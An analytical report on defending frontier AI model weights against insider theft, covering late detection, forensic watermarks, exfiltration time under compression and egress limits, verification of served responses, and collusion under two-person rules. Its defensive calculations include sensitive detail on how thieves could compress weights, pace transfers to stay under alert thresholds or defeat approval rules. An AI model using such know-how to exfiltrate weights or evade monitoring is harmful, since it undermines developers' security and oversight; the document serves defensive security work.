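Warning other people is more promising, particularly if the model has a dangerous ability. If a stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use its own copy to look for the same flaws and help the software's owners fix them before the thief attacks. Governments can watch for signs of misuse and try to keep the recipient from obtaining chips suitable for running the model. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives signatories five days to make a first report after they learn of a serious security breach, such as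 the theft of weights, so a theft that nobody discovers produces no warning.

In *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore, Sicherman adds that good records help the authorities avoid giving in to a hoax, in which somebody falsely claims to have stolen nuclear material and makes demands. An AI developer can test a claim of stolen weights more simply, by asking the person for a sample and comparing it with the original. A matching sample would not prove that the person has the whole model, but failure to produce one would be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

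Discovering a theft also lets the developer close the route and remove the thief, which may be the largest benefit. The comparison of A and B covered a single attempt, but an insider who escapes notice can return for the next model. Suppose the insider tries once for each of four successive models, stopping only after being detected, and that any detection, timely or late, leads the developer to the right person. The insider can try again after 36% of attempts under programme A and 7% under B. With h_late at 90, the total expected harm is 60.8 under A and 68.5 under B.

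Programme A is still better, but the gap has shrunk from about 24 to 8. The two programmes would now be equal if late detection reduced the harm of each theft only to about 78, rather than 49. A's advantage is therefore clearest against someone who plans to steal once and leave. Against an employee who intends to stay, a developer that neglects late detection is taking a much greater risk than it would appear from comparing single attempts.

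### How quickly late detection comes

The value of late detection depends on how late it is. A stolen model could lose most of its commercial value during a delay as long as the 19 months in the Google case. Long delays appear to be common. Moore, Mundie and Collins (2013) wrote in *A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk* that most organisations discover their insider risk only after an attack. They believed that combining technical records with supervisors' reports could shorten detection times by a third to a half, and planned to test this.

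Sicherman's paper gives a method for calculating the chance of late detection as time passes. For one type of insider and one recurring check, such as a monthly inventory, the evaluator estimates the chance that the first check after the theft finds it, and the chance that the second does if the first has missed it. A curve called the Weibull distribution then extends the trend to later checks.

In one of Sicherman's examples, the first check has a 50% chance of finding the loss and the second only 10%, perhaps because falsified records that worked once are likely to work again. The chance of having found the theft by check n is then

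1 − exp(−0.693 × n^0.204).

If a developer reviewed its logs monthly with these probabilities, it would have a 68% chance of discovering the theft within a year. The chance would be 84% if every review after the first had a 10% chance of discovering it, but Sicherman reports that practitioners considered this assumption too optimistic. It would be 55% if the reviews after the second were useless. All three figures are far below the 99.98% chance from twelve independent reviews with a 50% chance each.

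The result also depends on who does the check. If the insider is the only person who performs a daily inspection, Sicherman sets the chance that it detects the theft at practically zero. His model can show the effect of rotating the staff who take inventories or of adding an independent inventory. A developer could similarly have a different person review the logs each month, ideally someone without read access to the weights.

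Sicherman acknowledged that a probability over time does not show how much better it is to discover a theft after two days than after three. The harm formula can allow for this if h_late has more than one value. In an invented example, the harm is 80 if the developer discovers the theft at the first monthly review, 95 if it does so later in the year and 100 if it does not. With the 68% curve, the developer discovers half of all thefts in the first month, and the expected harm of a completed theft is about 89. This is still close to the harm of a theft nobody notices, because even early discovery comes after the copy has left.

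### Tracing a copy with a forensic watermark

A developer that finds a stolen model in use may not know when or where the thief copied it. The hidden marks described earlier, also called forensic watermarks, can record this information in the copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested such a mark and considered it the most promising of the three defences they studied.

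They encoded a 128-bit message, long enough to give the exact time and the data centre or server, with an error-correcting code so that they could still read it after some damage. They then spread the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. To help the mark survive further training, they changed the weights in a direction that training on a sample of text would not be expected to alter. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on a single Nvidia A100 chip, so a developer could give every copy its own mark.

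Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and the researchers recovered the whole message without error. The code they chose can reliably correct only about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%, so their result does not guarantee full recovery in other runs.

The evidence has larger gaps. Brown and colleagues tested only one layer and assumed that the others would behave similarly. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which a capable thief would probably make. They also do not report whether the mark survives heavy compression, although most of their paper concerns thieves who compress a model and then repair it with up to a billion tokens of training. That is roughly 800 times as much training as in the watermark test. The experiment supports using watermarks against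 a careless thief but does not establish whether they would work against a well-prepared one.

A watermark that survives would make the logs more useful, because knowing the server and hour of a theft might reduce a list of 50 suspects to two or three. That information could also support a prosecution or show the developer which route to close. But a state that runs a stolen model on its own computers has no reason to let investigators read the watermark.

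### Whether late detection deters thieves

Late detection could also prevent thefts if insiders expect to be caught. For single attempts with h_late at 90, programme B must deter about 38% of the attempts that would take place under A to reduce harm to the level under A (1 − 39.6/63.7). If the insider would return for each of four models, the required share falls to about 11%.

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more reliably than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that reliable log review may deter more insiders than longer prison sentences would.

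A 38% reduction in attempts looks ambitious, judging by research on policing. Programme B raises the chance that an attempt is ever detected from 64% to 93%, so attempts would have to fall by about 1.3% for each 1% rise in the chance of detection. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary estimated in 2018 that 10% more police in American cities reduces violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%, which is a much smaller effect in proportion. The comparison is rough, because hiring 10% more police probably raises the chance of being caught by less than 10%.

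Evidence from workplaces is closer to an insider's situation. In a field experiment published in 2002, Nagin and three colleagues varied how closely an employer monitored its call centre staff. A significant share of the employees cheated more when monitoring fell, but a substantial share did not change their behaviour. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them. These employees risked their jobs over minor dishonesty, so the result may not apply to a theft that could bring a prison sentence or a large payment from a foreign state.

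Moore and colleagues describe how weak monitoring could encourage insiders. An employee breaks a rule, sees that nobody reacts, concludes that the risk is low and goes further. Meanwhile, supervisors who trust the employee watch less closely, notice fewer warning signs and so trust the employee more. Both processes are plausible, and the work is based on real cases. However, Moore and colleagues assumed both processes in their model and did not measure how much monitoring reduces theft.

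Programme B may be a weaker deterrent than A for insiders who do not fear being identified. They care mainly about whether the theft will succeed, and the chance of success is 40% under A and 70% under B. The same is true of an intelligence service willing to sacrifice its recruit. Late detection can deter other insiders only if they know that somebody reviews the logs. A developer can tell its staff about these reviews without explaining how they work.

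Developers probably cannot measure the effect on their own staff. At the illustrative rate of one attempt per 10,000 people per year, a company that gives 1,000 people access would expect one attempt in ten years. A 38% reduction would lower that to 0.62 attempts in ten years, and the company would need many decades of data to tell the two rates apart.

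## How file size and transfer limits affect the chance of detection

The probability of detection at this last step depends on the size of the weights file and how much the thief can send each day. The developer has far more time to notice a transfer that takes 100 days than one that takes a day.

### Transfer time and the chance of escape

Brown and colleagues model a theft over a network with two short formulas. The number of days the transfer takes is

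T = file size ÷ (compression factor × amount sent per day).

If the developer has the same chance p of detecting the theft on each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − p)^T.

As an invented example, suppose the file is one terabyte, the thief sends 10 gigabytes a day, and p is 0.02. The table shows what happens if the thief first makes the file smaller.

| Reduction in size | File to send | Transfer time | Chance of escape |
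|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 13% |
| 4 times | 250 GB | 25 days | 60% |
| 16 times | 62.5 GB | 6.25 days | 88% |
| 100 times | 10 GB | 1 day | 98% |

The first fourfold reduction has the largest effect. It needs no special skill, because developers often run their own models at a half or a quarter of the original size. To bring the thief's chance of escape with the 62.5-gigabyte file back to 13%, the developer would have to cut the amount the thief can take each day to 625 megabytes or raise p from 2% to about 28%.

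The evaluator can treat the transfer as one step in the earlier formula for a multi-step theft, with a detection probability of 1 − (1 − p)^T. In the three-step example, the thief got past the first two measures 56% of the time. If the last step is transferring the full file, the overall chance of detection is 93%, compared with 51% for a file 16 times smaller. To count only timely detection, the evaluator should subtract the response time from T. If the team needs three days to find and stop a transfer, the transfer of the smaller file succeeds 94% of the time.

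Compression makes little difference when p, the daily chance of detection, is very low or very high. The thief escapes 90% of the time even with the full file if p is 0.1%, and fails almost every time even with the compressed file if p is 50%.

### How far the file can shrink

Brown and colleagues claim that a thief could shrink a model by 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", because retraining the model afterwards to repair the damage is practical for a thief, though not for a developer. Their experiments support the lower figure better than the higher one.

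Brown and colleagues shrank Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, by about 14 times, which they round to 16. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gets about 25%, compared with 56.5% for the original. The score of a version with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at a reduction of about 10 times, but that version received only a twentieth as much retraining. The case for reductions of 100 times or more relies on a model with 70 billion parameters whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed. Brown and colleagues did not run that model through full tests, so their work doesn't show whether it would still have been useful.

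A factor of 16 is a reasonable cautious assumption for an assessor who has no better figure, and 100 is more of a stress test. A developer that has measured the goal quantity for its own model should use that measurement instead.

Brown and colleagues also consider the theft of a model about the size attributed to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and a 3.6-terabyte file. The thief hides data in a public service's responses to its users. They assume 100 million daily users, and their upper limits imply that stolen weights can make up at most 0.02% of the outgoing data. The times below follow from those assumptions and a 32-fold reduction in file size.

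| What each user receives per day | Stolen data per day | Full file | File 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Adding one image per user shortens the transfer even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the final images and sound, so that the link out of the language model's servers carries little more than text.

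The model uses a daily detection chance of 0.1%, on the assumption that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. This figure is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. The model also leaves out the computing work needed to compress the weights, which the developer might notice on its servers.

Brown and colleagues model an intruder who has already reached unencrypted weights, and they explicitly exclude someone on the premises who could copy the weights to a USB drive. An insider might be able to do that, and might also know which traffic nobody checks. The paper's escape probabilities are therefore a poor guide to insider theft unless the developer has closed the physical routes and estimated p separately for people with authority over the monitoring.

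### Defences that change the weights

Besides the forensic watermark, which helps only after a theft, Brown and colleagues tested two ways to make the transfer itself harder. One was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model further so that its weights would compress less well. This raised the amount of data needed to preserve the model by 3–10%, though the results were noisy. In the invented example, a 10% larger file would take 6.9 days to transfer instead of 6.25, and the thief's chance of escaping would fall from 88% to 87%. The defence is hardly worth using unless someone finds a much stronger version.

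The other defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers. Pieces stolen before and after a change then do not fit together, but the defence does nothing against a thief who finishes between two changes. A slower thief can also undo some of the changes. The researchers recovered useful weights for one layer with only tens of steps of retraining, though recovering a whole model appeared to be much harder. The defence might therefore make a slow theft more difficult, but an estimate should not count on it to prevent one.

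### The comparison with protracted nuclear theft

An insider who removes plutonium in 20 small portions has to pass the exit detectors 20 times. If each trip has an independent 5% chance of detection, the insider completes all 20 with a probability of 36%. Inventories add to the risk. If the theft lasts five months and each monthly inventory has a 20% chance of revealing the loss, the chance of escaping everything falls to 12%. (These figures are invented.)

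The US Department of Energy required its facilities to evaluate this kind of theft. In 1992 the developers of ASSESS, the program that finds an insider's weakest path, described a new module for doing so. The module handles several types of insider, each acting alone and without violence. It models repeated encounters with guards and controls, as well as accounting checks that recur during the theft. It plots the probability of detection against the time since the theft began.

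A developer could draw the same curve for weights by replacing the inventory with a regular comparison of outgoing data against approved work. If the comparisons were monthly, at least three would fall within a 100-day transfer, but a 6.25-day transfer would have only about a 21% chance of including one. Weekly comparisons would raise that chance to 89%. The developer should therefore base the interval on the shortest plausible transfer time, calculated from the model's compressed size.

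Repetition is also less certain to raise the chance of detection for weights than for plutonium. A person carrying plutonium has to repeat a dangerous act, and may be nervous or unlucky on any of the 20 trips. A transfer between computers can run for 100 days after a single decision, and if the monitoring misses it one day for a technical reason, it will probably miss it the next day too.

### Why the daily chance of detection is not constant

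Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitors do not cover the thief's route, and that otherwise they have a 4% chance of detecting the transfer each day. The average daily chance of detection is still 2%, but the thief's chance of completing the 100-day transfer undetected rises from 13% under the simple formula to 51%. For the 6.25-day transfer, it rises only from 88% to 89%. If the monitors may never cover the thief's route, as may have happened in the Google case, a long transfer protects the developer much less than the formula implies.

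The daily chance of detection also depends on how much the thief sends, because large transfers stand out. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models this as a game between an attacker already inside a network and a defender who monitors it. The attacker chooses one of two routes and the number of rounds over which to spread the data. For each link, the defender chooses how many standard deviations traffic may rise above its average before it triggers an alert. Any alert on the attacker's route stops the theft, but the defender pays 100 units to investigate each alert, including false ones. The model sets the cost of lost data at 100,000.

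When every link had the same threshold, 1.5 standard deviations stopped nearly all theft but required a constantly high number of inspections. A threshold of 3 required fewer inspections but let much more data escape. Under the normal distribution that Caulfield assumes, innocent traffic crosses the lower threshold in 6.7% of rounds and the higher one in 0.13%.

Caulfield then let both sides choose their best strategies. The attacker obtained about 1.1 of the 20 available units of data on average. As the amount of data grew, the attacker's total hardly changed, but the attacker chose a longer duration, rising from 40–50 rounds to 280–350. The attacker kept the rate roughly constant because the rate triggers alerts. When traffic varied more, the attacker could send data faster and obtain more of it. The defender did best by setting lower thresholds on the steadier links.

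In the game, the attacker gains from every piece of data, whereas a small fragment of a model is probably useless. Caulfield also points out that real investigators may dismiss a genuine alert as false, which would give the attacker more time. The game's numbers are illustrative, so the relationship between rate and detection is more useful to an assessor than the figure of 1.1 units.

The same relationship shows how to improve p without causing more false alarms. Suppose that daily traffic has a standard deviation of 20 gigabytes and an alert requires a rise of 50 gigabytes above the average. An extra 10 gigabytes a day then triggers an alert 2.3% of the time, and an extra 50 gigabytes does so half the time. If the developer makes its traffic steadier, with a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes, it can lower the threshold to 25. False alarms remain as rare as before, on about 0.6% of days,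 but the extra 10 gigabytes now triggers an alert 6.7% of the time. The full one-terabyte file would almost never escape, though the file 16 times smaller still would about 65% of the time. (These figures are invented too.)

A developer should stage transfers at several rates when it tests its monitors. A single test with a large, fast transfer would overestimate p for an insider who copies the weights out slowly.

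### What an egress limit needs in order to work

An egress limit caps the total data that may leave, so it slows the thief even if nobody notices the theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits Greenblatt with proposing such limits in 2024 to make stealing a model take prohibitively long. It also reports that compression to about one bit per parameter is probably feasible, which would make the limits less effective. That estimate comes from earlier work by two of the researchers who wrote the compression paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

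Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the measures protecting the company's model weights. Anthropic said it could block suspicious traffic when it saw unusual bandwidth use. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to send out the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low. Introducing the limits also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped its detection work.

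The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims at protection against the most capable states, proposes a stricter version. It would keep the weights in isolated areas of the network, called weight enclaves, and use hardware to limit the rate at which data can leave, so that the cap would hold even if other controls failed. The draft acknowledges that this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it asks for different controls where it is not.

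Whether that assumption holds depends on who uses the model. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes. If 1,000 employees each need that much per day from an internal model, a limit of 30 megabytes a day is enough. A thief who could use the whole allowance would need nearly six years to send out the 62.5-gigabyte file from the earlier example. If the employees also run AI agents that produce 100 times as much text, the limit has to rise to 3 gigabytes a day, and the same theft takes three weeks. A public service that gives 100 million people ten pages a day sends out 3 terabytes daily. At that rate the file could leave in half an hour, so a cap on total traffic offers almost no protection by itself.

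Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how to shrink legitimate traffic so that developers can set stricter limits. They compressed chat text to about 10% of its size without changing a word. On a set of mathematics problems, they reached 3–4% by having the model rewrite its answers more concisely. Compressing outputs helps most where traffic is already low. Even at 3–4%, the public service above would send around 100 gigabytes a day, still more than the 62.5-gigabyte file.

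They also tested a much tighter limit, where a small model outside the protected area writes the answer and the large model only replies "yes" or "no" to ten questions about it. The small model then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model could solve on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. It often improved nearly as much when it answered the questions itself, so some of the gain came from checking its own work. Users who need the large model's full ability would lose a great deal, but a developer might accept that for a model too dangerous to serve in any other way.

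The limit must also cover the site's total transfers. If 1,000 servers may each send one gigabyte a day, a thief who controls all of them can send a terabyte a day. Raising the limit should require more than one person, because otherwise its reliability depends on a single employee.

Transfer limits also complicate legitimate work, because a developer sometimes has to move the weights to another site. Thiergart and colleagues would send anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. This keeps the network limit intact but gives a few employees a reason to handle a complete copy, so the developer has to keep the key away from the people who carry the device. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

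### Checking the responses that leave

Where legitimate traffic is too large for a strict cap, the developer can try to reduce the share that a thief could use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking whether the model produced the responses that its servers send out. The developer logs each response and the settings used to generate it. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and compares the results with the logged responses. Hiding data in a response changes it, so the two versions should differ by more than the small amount that hardware causes by itself.

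The researchers calculated how much information a thief could hide without failing the check. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of the information in the responses, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They estimate that this would make a theft take at least 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model on a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

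By then the model might have lost most of its commercial value. But the calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress the file by a factor of 16, the 200 days would fall to 12.5. A security team would still have time to respond, but the model would not yet be outdated. The check and an egress limit work better together, because the check reduces the share of traffic a thief can use and the limit reduces the total traffic.

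The result also holds only if the verification server and the logs are trustworthy and nobody who might steal the weights knows which responses the server will rerun. An insider might be able to break these conditions, so a developer should keep the people who run the model away from the verification system. The tests used models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts, so the figure of 200 may not hold for a much larger model or for prompts that a thief has chosen carefully.

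### Copies on a storage device

The check on responses and the egress limit don't apply to a copy that someone carries out of the building. The copying time depends on the speed of the portable drive, and the thief passes the exit once. The formula (1 − p)^T doesn't fit this case because p describes network monitoring, and setting T to a fraction of a day would give a misleading chance of escape close to 100%. The evaluator needs to model this path separately, with its own probabilities for connecting the device, copying the files and leaving the premises.

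As a last invented example, suppose these controls together catch 30% of attempts, and the developer lowers its network limit so that it catches 87% of transfers instead of 12%. A thief who can use either route, and knows how well each is guarded, will now carry the device instead of using the network. The chance of detecting that thief rises from 12% to only 30%, and lowering the network limit further would not increase it.

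## Two or more insiders working together

The estimates so far mostly assume that the thief acts alone. An accomplice can weaken several controls at once, but the thief has to recruit one first, and anyone the thief asks may report the request.

### What an accomplice adds

Two insiders can combine their access, for example if one can copy the encrypted weights and the other can use the key. An accomplice can also approve an export that has no legitimate purpose or, if they work on the security team, silence alarms.

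In the invented three-step theft, controlling the alarms from the last two steps cut the chance of detection from 72% to 20%. Few people both handle weights and review the alarms about them, but an engineer and an analyst working together can do both. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Evaluators should therefore consider security staff as possible accomplices.

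Recruiting the analyst may still be a bad idea for the engineer. Suppose the engineer has a 20% chance of finding a willing analyst before somebody reports the plot. The chance of recruiting one and then escaping detection is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, compared with 28% for the engineer alone. Recruitment would have to succeed more than 35% of the time to be worth the risk. If nobody can get past a control alone, a thief has to take that risk or give up.

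### Outside partners and passive helpers

An insider can avoid approaching colleagues by working with an outsider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, states that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group have the greatest potential to cause harm. In the three-step example, an outside specialist might reduce the chance of detection at the last step from 0.5 to 0.2, lowering the overall chance from 72% to 55%. However, the partners have to communicate, and if investigators have an independent 20% chance of noticing the contact, the overall chance of detection rises to 64%.

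An intelligence service can also recruit two insiders without telling either about the other. The service risks being reported each time it approaches someone, but neither insider can later expose the other. A developer that catches one insider should therefore check whether anyone else helped, even if the insider sincerely claims to have acted alone.

A passive helper supplies only information and never touches the weights, so the file logs may contain little evidence of the help. In the earlier example of two complete paths, the chance of detection was 62% on one and 37% on the other. A helper can reduce the thief's chance of detection by that much just by telling them which path is weaker.

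The helper may be a former employee. A case card from Sandia National Laboratories describes a former security guard who told thieves the distance between a bank vault and a building they had rented. He received about $2.1 million from a theft worth $84.6 million. A sister-in-law later reported him to the police because she was jealous of the money he had spent on another sister-in-law. People outside a plot can therefore expose it, but for model weights, a tip after the theft would be late detection.

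### How nuclear evaluators treat collusion

The ASSESS program for nuclear sites had a module for "hand-off collusion", in which an insider passes stolen material to outsiders. According to the overview by Al-Ayat and colleagues, the module calculated the probability that the site's protection would defeat the plot for various types of insider. An evaluator can assess weight theft similarly, using the insider's detection probabilities up to the hand-off and the outsider's after it. The overview lists insiders, outsiders and hand-offs between them as threats ASSESS covered, but not two insiders working together.

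Theft by a group of insiders is harder to analyse than theft by one because there are more combinations to examine. In the earlier example, a developer with six types of insider and four places where it keeps weights had 24 combinations. With two insiders, who may be of the same type, there are 84, and with three there are 224. Each group can also divide the work in several ways.

The IAEA acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that evaluating the measures that help prevent collusion may be a good approach. Its examples are surveillance, compartmentalisation and preventive measures such as vetting. A developer could check whether anyone can both request and approve an export, or whether engineers can find out who will review their alarms. These checks can reveal a weakness that many pairs of insiders could exploit, but they do not produce a probability.

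### A two-person rule for 50 people

Suppose that 50 people can take part in exporting weights, and that each has a 0.001 chance over ten years of becoming willing to steal them. That matches the illustrative attempt rate used earlier, so the chance that at least one of the 50 becomes willing is again about 4.9%.

Under a two-person rule, a single thief is not enough. If people turn independently, the chance that at least two do so is

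1 − 0.999^50 − (50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49) = 0.12%.

On this calculation, the rule reduces the risk by a factor of about 41, but that leaves out the possibility that one thief persuades a colleague to help.

Suppose instead that the first thief approaches colleagues one at a time. Each has a 0.05 chance of joining and a 0.20 chance of reporting the approach, which ends the plot. The remaining 75% refuse but say nothing, so the thief can try someone else. The chance that somebody joins before anybody reports is

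0.05 + (0.75 × 0.05) + (0.75² × 0.05) + … = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2.

The plot succeeds or collapses after four approaches on average, so a thief with 49 colleagues is very unlikely to run out of people to ask. Multiplying the 4.9% chance of a thief by the 0.2 chance that the thief recruits a partner gives about a 1% chance of a working pair over ten years. That is eight times the chance if insiders turn only independently. The two-person rule therefore reduces the risk by a factor of five, compared with 41 if insiders turn independently.

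The difference is even larger for a rule that requires three people. Requiring a third person reduces the risk by another factor of about 60 if each person decides independently to steal, but only by another factor of five if the thief recruits both accomplices.

The independent model counts pairs of insiders who turn in different years and never learn of each other, so it overstates the chance that two could cooperate. The recruitment model assumes that every thief keeps asking until somebody joins or reports them. If thieves instead give up after one refusal, each has only a 5% chance of finding an accomplice, and the ten-year figure falls from 1% to 0.24%.

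The comparison also depends on how common thieves are. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weight security, gave a much more pessimistic example to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He supposed that a chief executive was 98% confident in each of 50 employees, which gives a chance of nearly two-thirds that at least one would leak the weights. With the same figures, the chance that at least two would do so independently is 26%, so a two-person rule would offer limited protection even without recruitment. Nevo's 98% is an illustrative level of trust, not a measurement of how many employees would steal.

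The chance that a colleague joins the plot and the chance that a colleague reports it matter just as much. The table uses invented values for both and keeps the 0.001 chance that each person turns.

| Chance of joining | Chance of reporting | Recruitment succeeds first | Working pair within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 2.4% |
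| 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 3.9% |

The last row might describe a thief who asks only close friends. The result depends only on the ratio between the chance that a person joins and the chance that they report the approach, so doubling the chance of reporting helps as much as halving the chance of joining. A developer can probably improve reporting more easily, because it can train people to recognise improper requests and make them easy to report.

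### Evidence from heists and nuclear thefts

Attacks on nuclear material are so rare that they offer little history to study (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia report draws lessons learned from ‘perfect heists’ for national security*). In *The Perfect Heist*, Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues (2015) therefore examined 23 thefts and attempted thefts of cash, gold, gems, art and other valuables. They identified 27 insiders, including customers and tenants of the places attacked.

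| How the person became an insider to the theft | Share of the 27 insiders |
|---|---|
| Thieves coerced the person | 41% |
| The person joined the organisation in order to rob it | 18% |
| The person saw an opportunity after joining | 15% |
| Thieves used the person without the person's knowledge | 15% |
| Thieves recruited the person | 11% |

Thieves recruited only three of the 27. Lafleur and colleagues explain that recruitment is risky because the person may refuse and alert the authorities. The recruitment model is meant to represent this risk. But the three cases cannot show how often recruitment succeeds, because a list of famous heists will rarely include a plot that ended when a colleague called the police.

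More of the heists involved several insiders than one, but only the robbery of the Knightsbridge Safe Deposit Centre in London involved more than one willing insider. Valerio Viccei had rented a box at the centre in order to rob it, and he worked with its owner, Parvez Latif. Lafleur and colleagues class Latif as a recruit, so the only willing pair fits the recruitment model better than the independent model. Viccei hid Latif's role from the rest of the gang, who learned of it only at their trials.

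Conspiracies appear more often in a broader collection of crimes. Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues studied 62 reported cases for the US Department of Energy in *Insider Crime* (1990), and Bunn and Sagan put the share involving conspiracies at about 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 20%. In the example of 50 people, consider only the decades in which at least one person turns. Two or more turn independently in 2.4% of those decades, and recruitment succeeds in 20% of them if every thief tries it. The observed 10% lies between these two figures, but the comparison is loose because the crimes took place in organisations of different sizes and many of the thieves may not have needed help.

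Insiders have also conspired at nuclear sites. Bunn and Sagan describe a 1998 plot in which insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service claimed credit for stopping them. Bunn and Sagan do not say how the conspirators found one another, so the case does not help choose between the models. It shows that a group of insiders is a credible threat, although no expert in a survey Bunn and Sagan cite rated multiple insiders as a highly credible threat.

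A shared grievance can turn several insiders against their organisation or leader at about the same time. In October 1984, two Sikh bodyguards conspired to assassinate the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, months after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. One was a long-standing guard and a personal favourite. When insiders share a grievance, a second person is much more likely to turn once the first has, and may need little persuading. A developer could face a similar problem if many employees strongly opposed a decision about how it used its models.

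### Whether colleagues would report an approach

Nobody appears to have measured how often employees report a request to help steal model weights. Studies of other warning signs are discouraging. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour by 97% of these insiders before the attack, but the organisations ignored it. The figure covers only attacks that went ahead, so it leaves out cases in which a report prevented one.

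Workers do not always report suspicious behaviour, even when rules require it. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The plants required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those colleagues reported his remarks.

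A request to join a theft is much clearer evidence than an offensive remark, so people may be more likely to report it. But a careful recruiter would probably begin with a small, innocent-sounding favour, such as approving a late request without the usual paperwork. An employee might not recognise this as recruitment, or might not want to get a friend into trouble. The IAEA wants managers to encourage staff to report unusual activity without fear of discipline. A developer could let people report an odd request without accusing the person who made it.

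A developer could also stage improper requests and count how many employees report them. Staff should know that the developer runs such tests, because secret tests could damage the trust that reporting depends on. If employees report four of 20 staged requests, the observed rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. If each employee approached has a 0.05 chance of joining, the chance that an insider recruits someone before being reported could be anywhere from 10% to 47%. That range is wide, but it is better than assuming without a test that loyal employees always speak up.

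### How the two-person rule fails

Thieves can coerce two people who would never have colluded willingly. Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves disguised as police officers took the families of two managers hostage and forced the men to help steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. Vetting would not have removed the threat to the families, and neither would a high rate of reporting ordinary attempts to recruit staff.

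Coercion can easily make up most of the estimated risk. If there is a 0.5% chance that a gang or state coerces a suitable pair of insiders over ten years, the risk from coercion is about four times the risk from pairs who turn independently. The 0.5% is an invented figure, but 11 of the 27 insiders in the heist study acted under coercion, though violent robbers may use it more often than people who want a computer file.

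A developer can make coercion harder by using approvers in different cities and giving each a discreet way to signal distress. In one of the heists that Lafleur and colleagues studied, a bank manager alerted a colleague with a disguised message in a phone call, and the colleague called the police. A compulsory waiting period also helps, because kidnappers would have to hold their hostages until the export went through.

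An honest approver may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. For the two-person rule at nuclear sites, the IAEA asks for two trained people who can see each other and the material and can recognise an unauthorised act. It warns that long friendship can make them complacent and advises managers to rotate the pairs.

Watching someone in person is less effective when they work on a computer, and the IAEA says that escorting people does not provide enough protection for computer systems. An observer may see an engineer type a command but not understand what it will do. Whoever approves a transfer therefore needs to see exactly which files will move and where they will go, in a form that the requester cannot alter.

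If honest approvers wrongly accept 40% of well-disguised requests and an attempt to recruit an approver has a 20% chance of success, a thief is more likely to succeed by deception. The chance that a thief appears and gets past the rule within ten years is then about 2%, even if nobody agrees to help. An evaluator should estimate recruitment and deception separately and assume that a well-informed thief will choose the easier one.

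Approvers who receive too many routine requests can be easier to deceive. In 2012 three protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and set off several detectors. A new system had made false alarms ten times as common, and the guards had grown so used to them that they did not check promptly. An employee who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them. Reserving the two-person rule for rare, important actions helps keep approvers attentive.

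Assigning approvers at random can also help. If the system chooses each approver from a group of ten and the thief has recruited one of them, a request has a 90% chance of going to someone honest. This protection disappears if the thief can see who is on duty and wait for the accomplice's turn, or can withdraw and resubmit requests unnoticed until the accomplice is assigned.

### Multi-party approval and split keys

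For model weights, a two-person rule usually means multi-party approval. One person asks to export a particular file to a particular destination. The system shows those details to one or more other people and carries out the export only after enough of them approve. Each approver should have an account that nobody else can log in to, because one person who controls two accounts can satisfy the rule alone.

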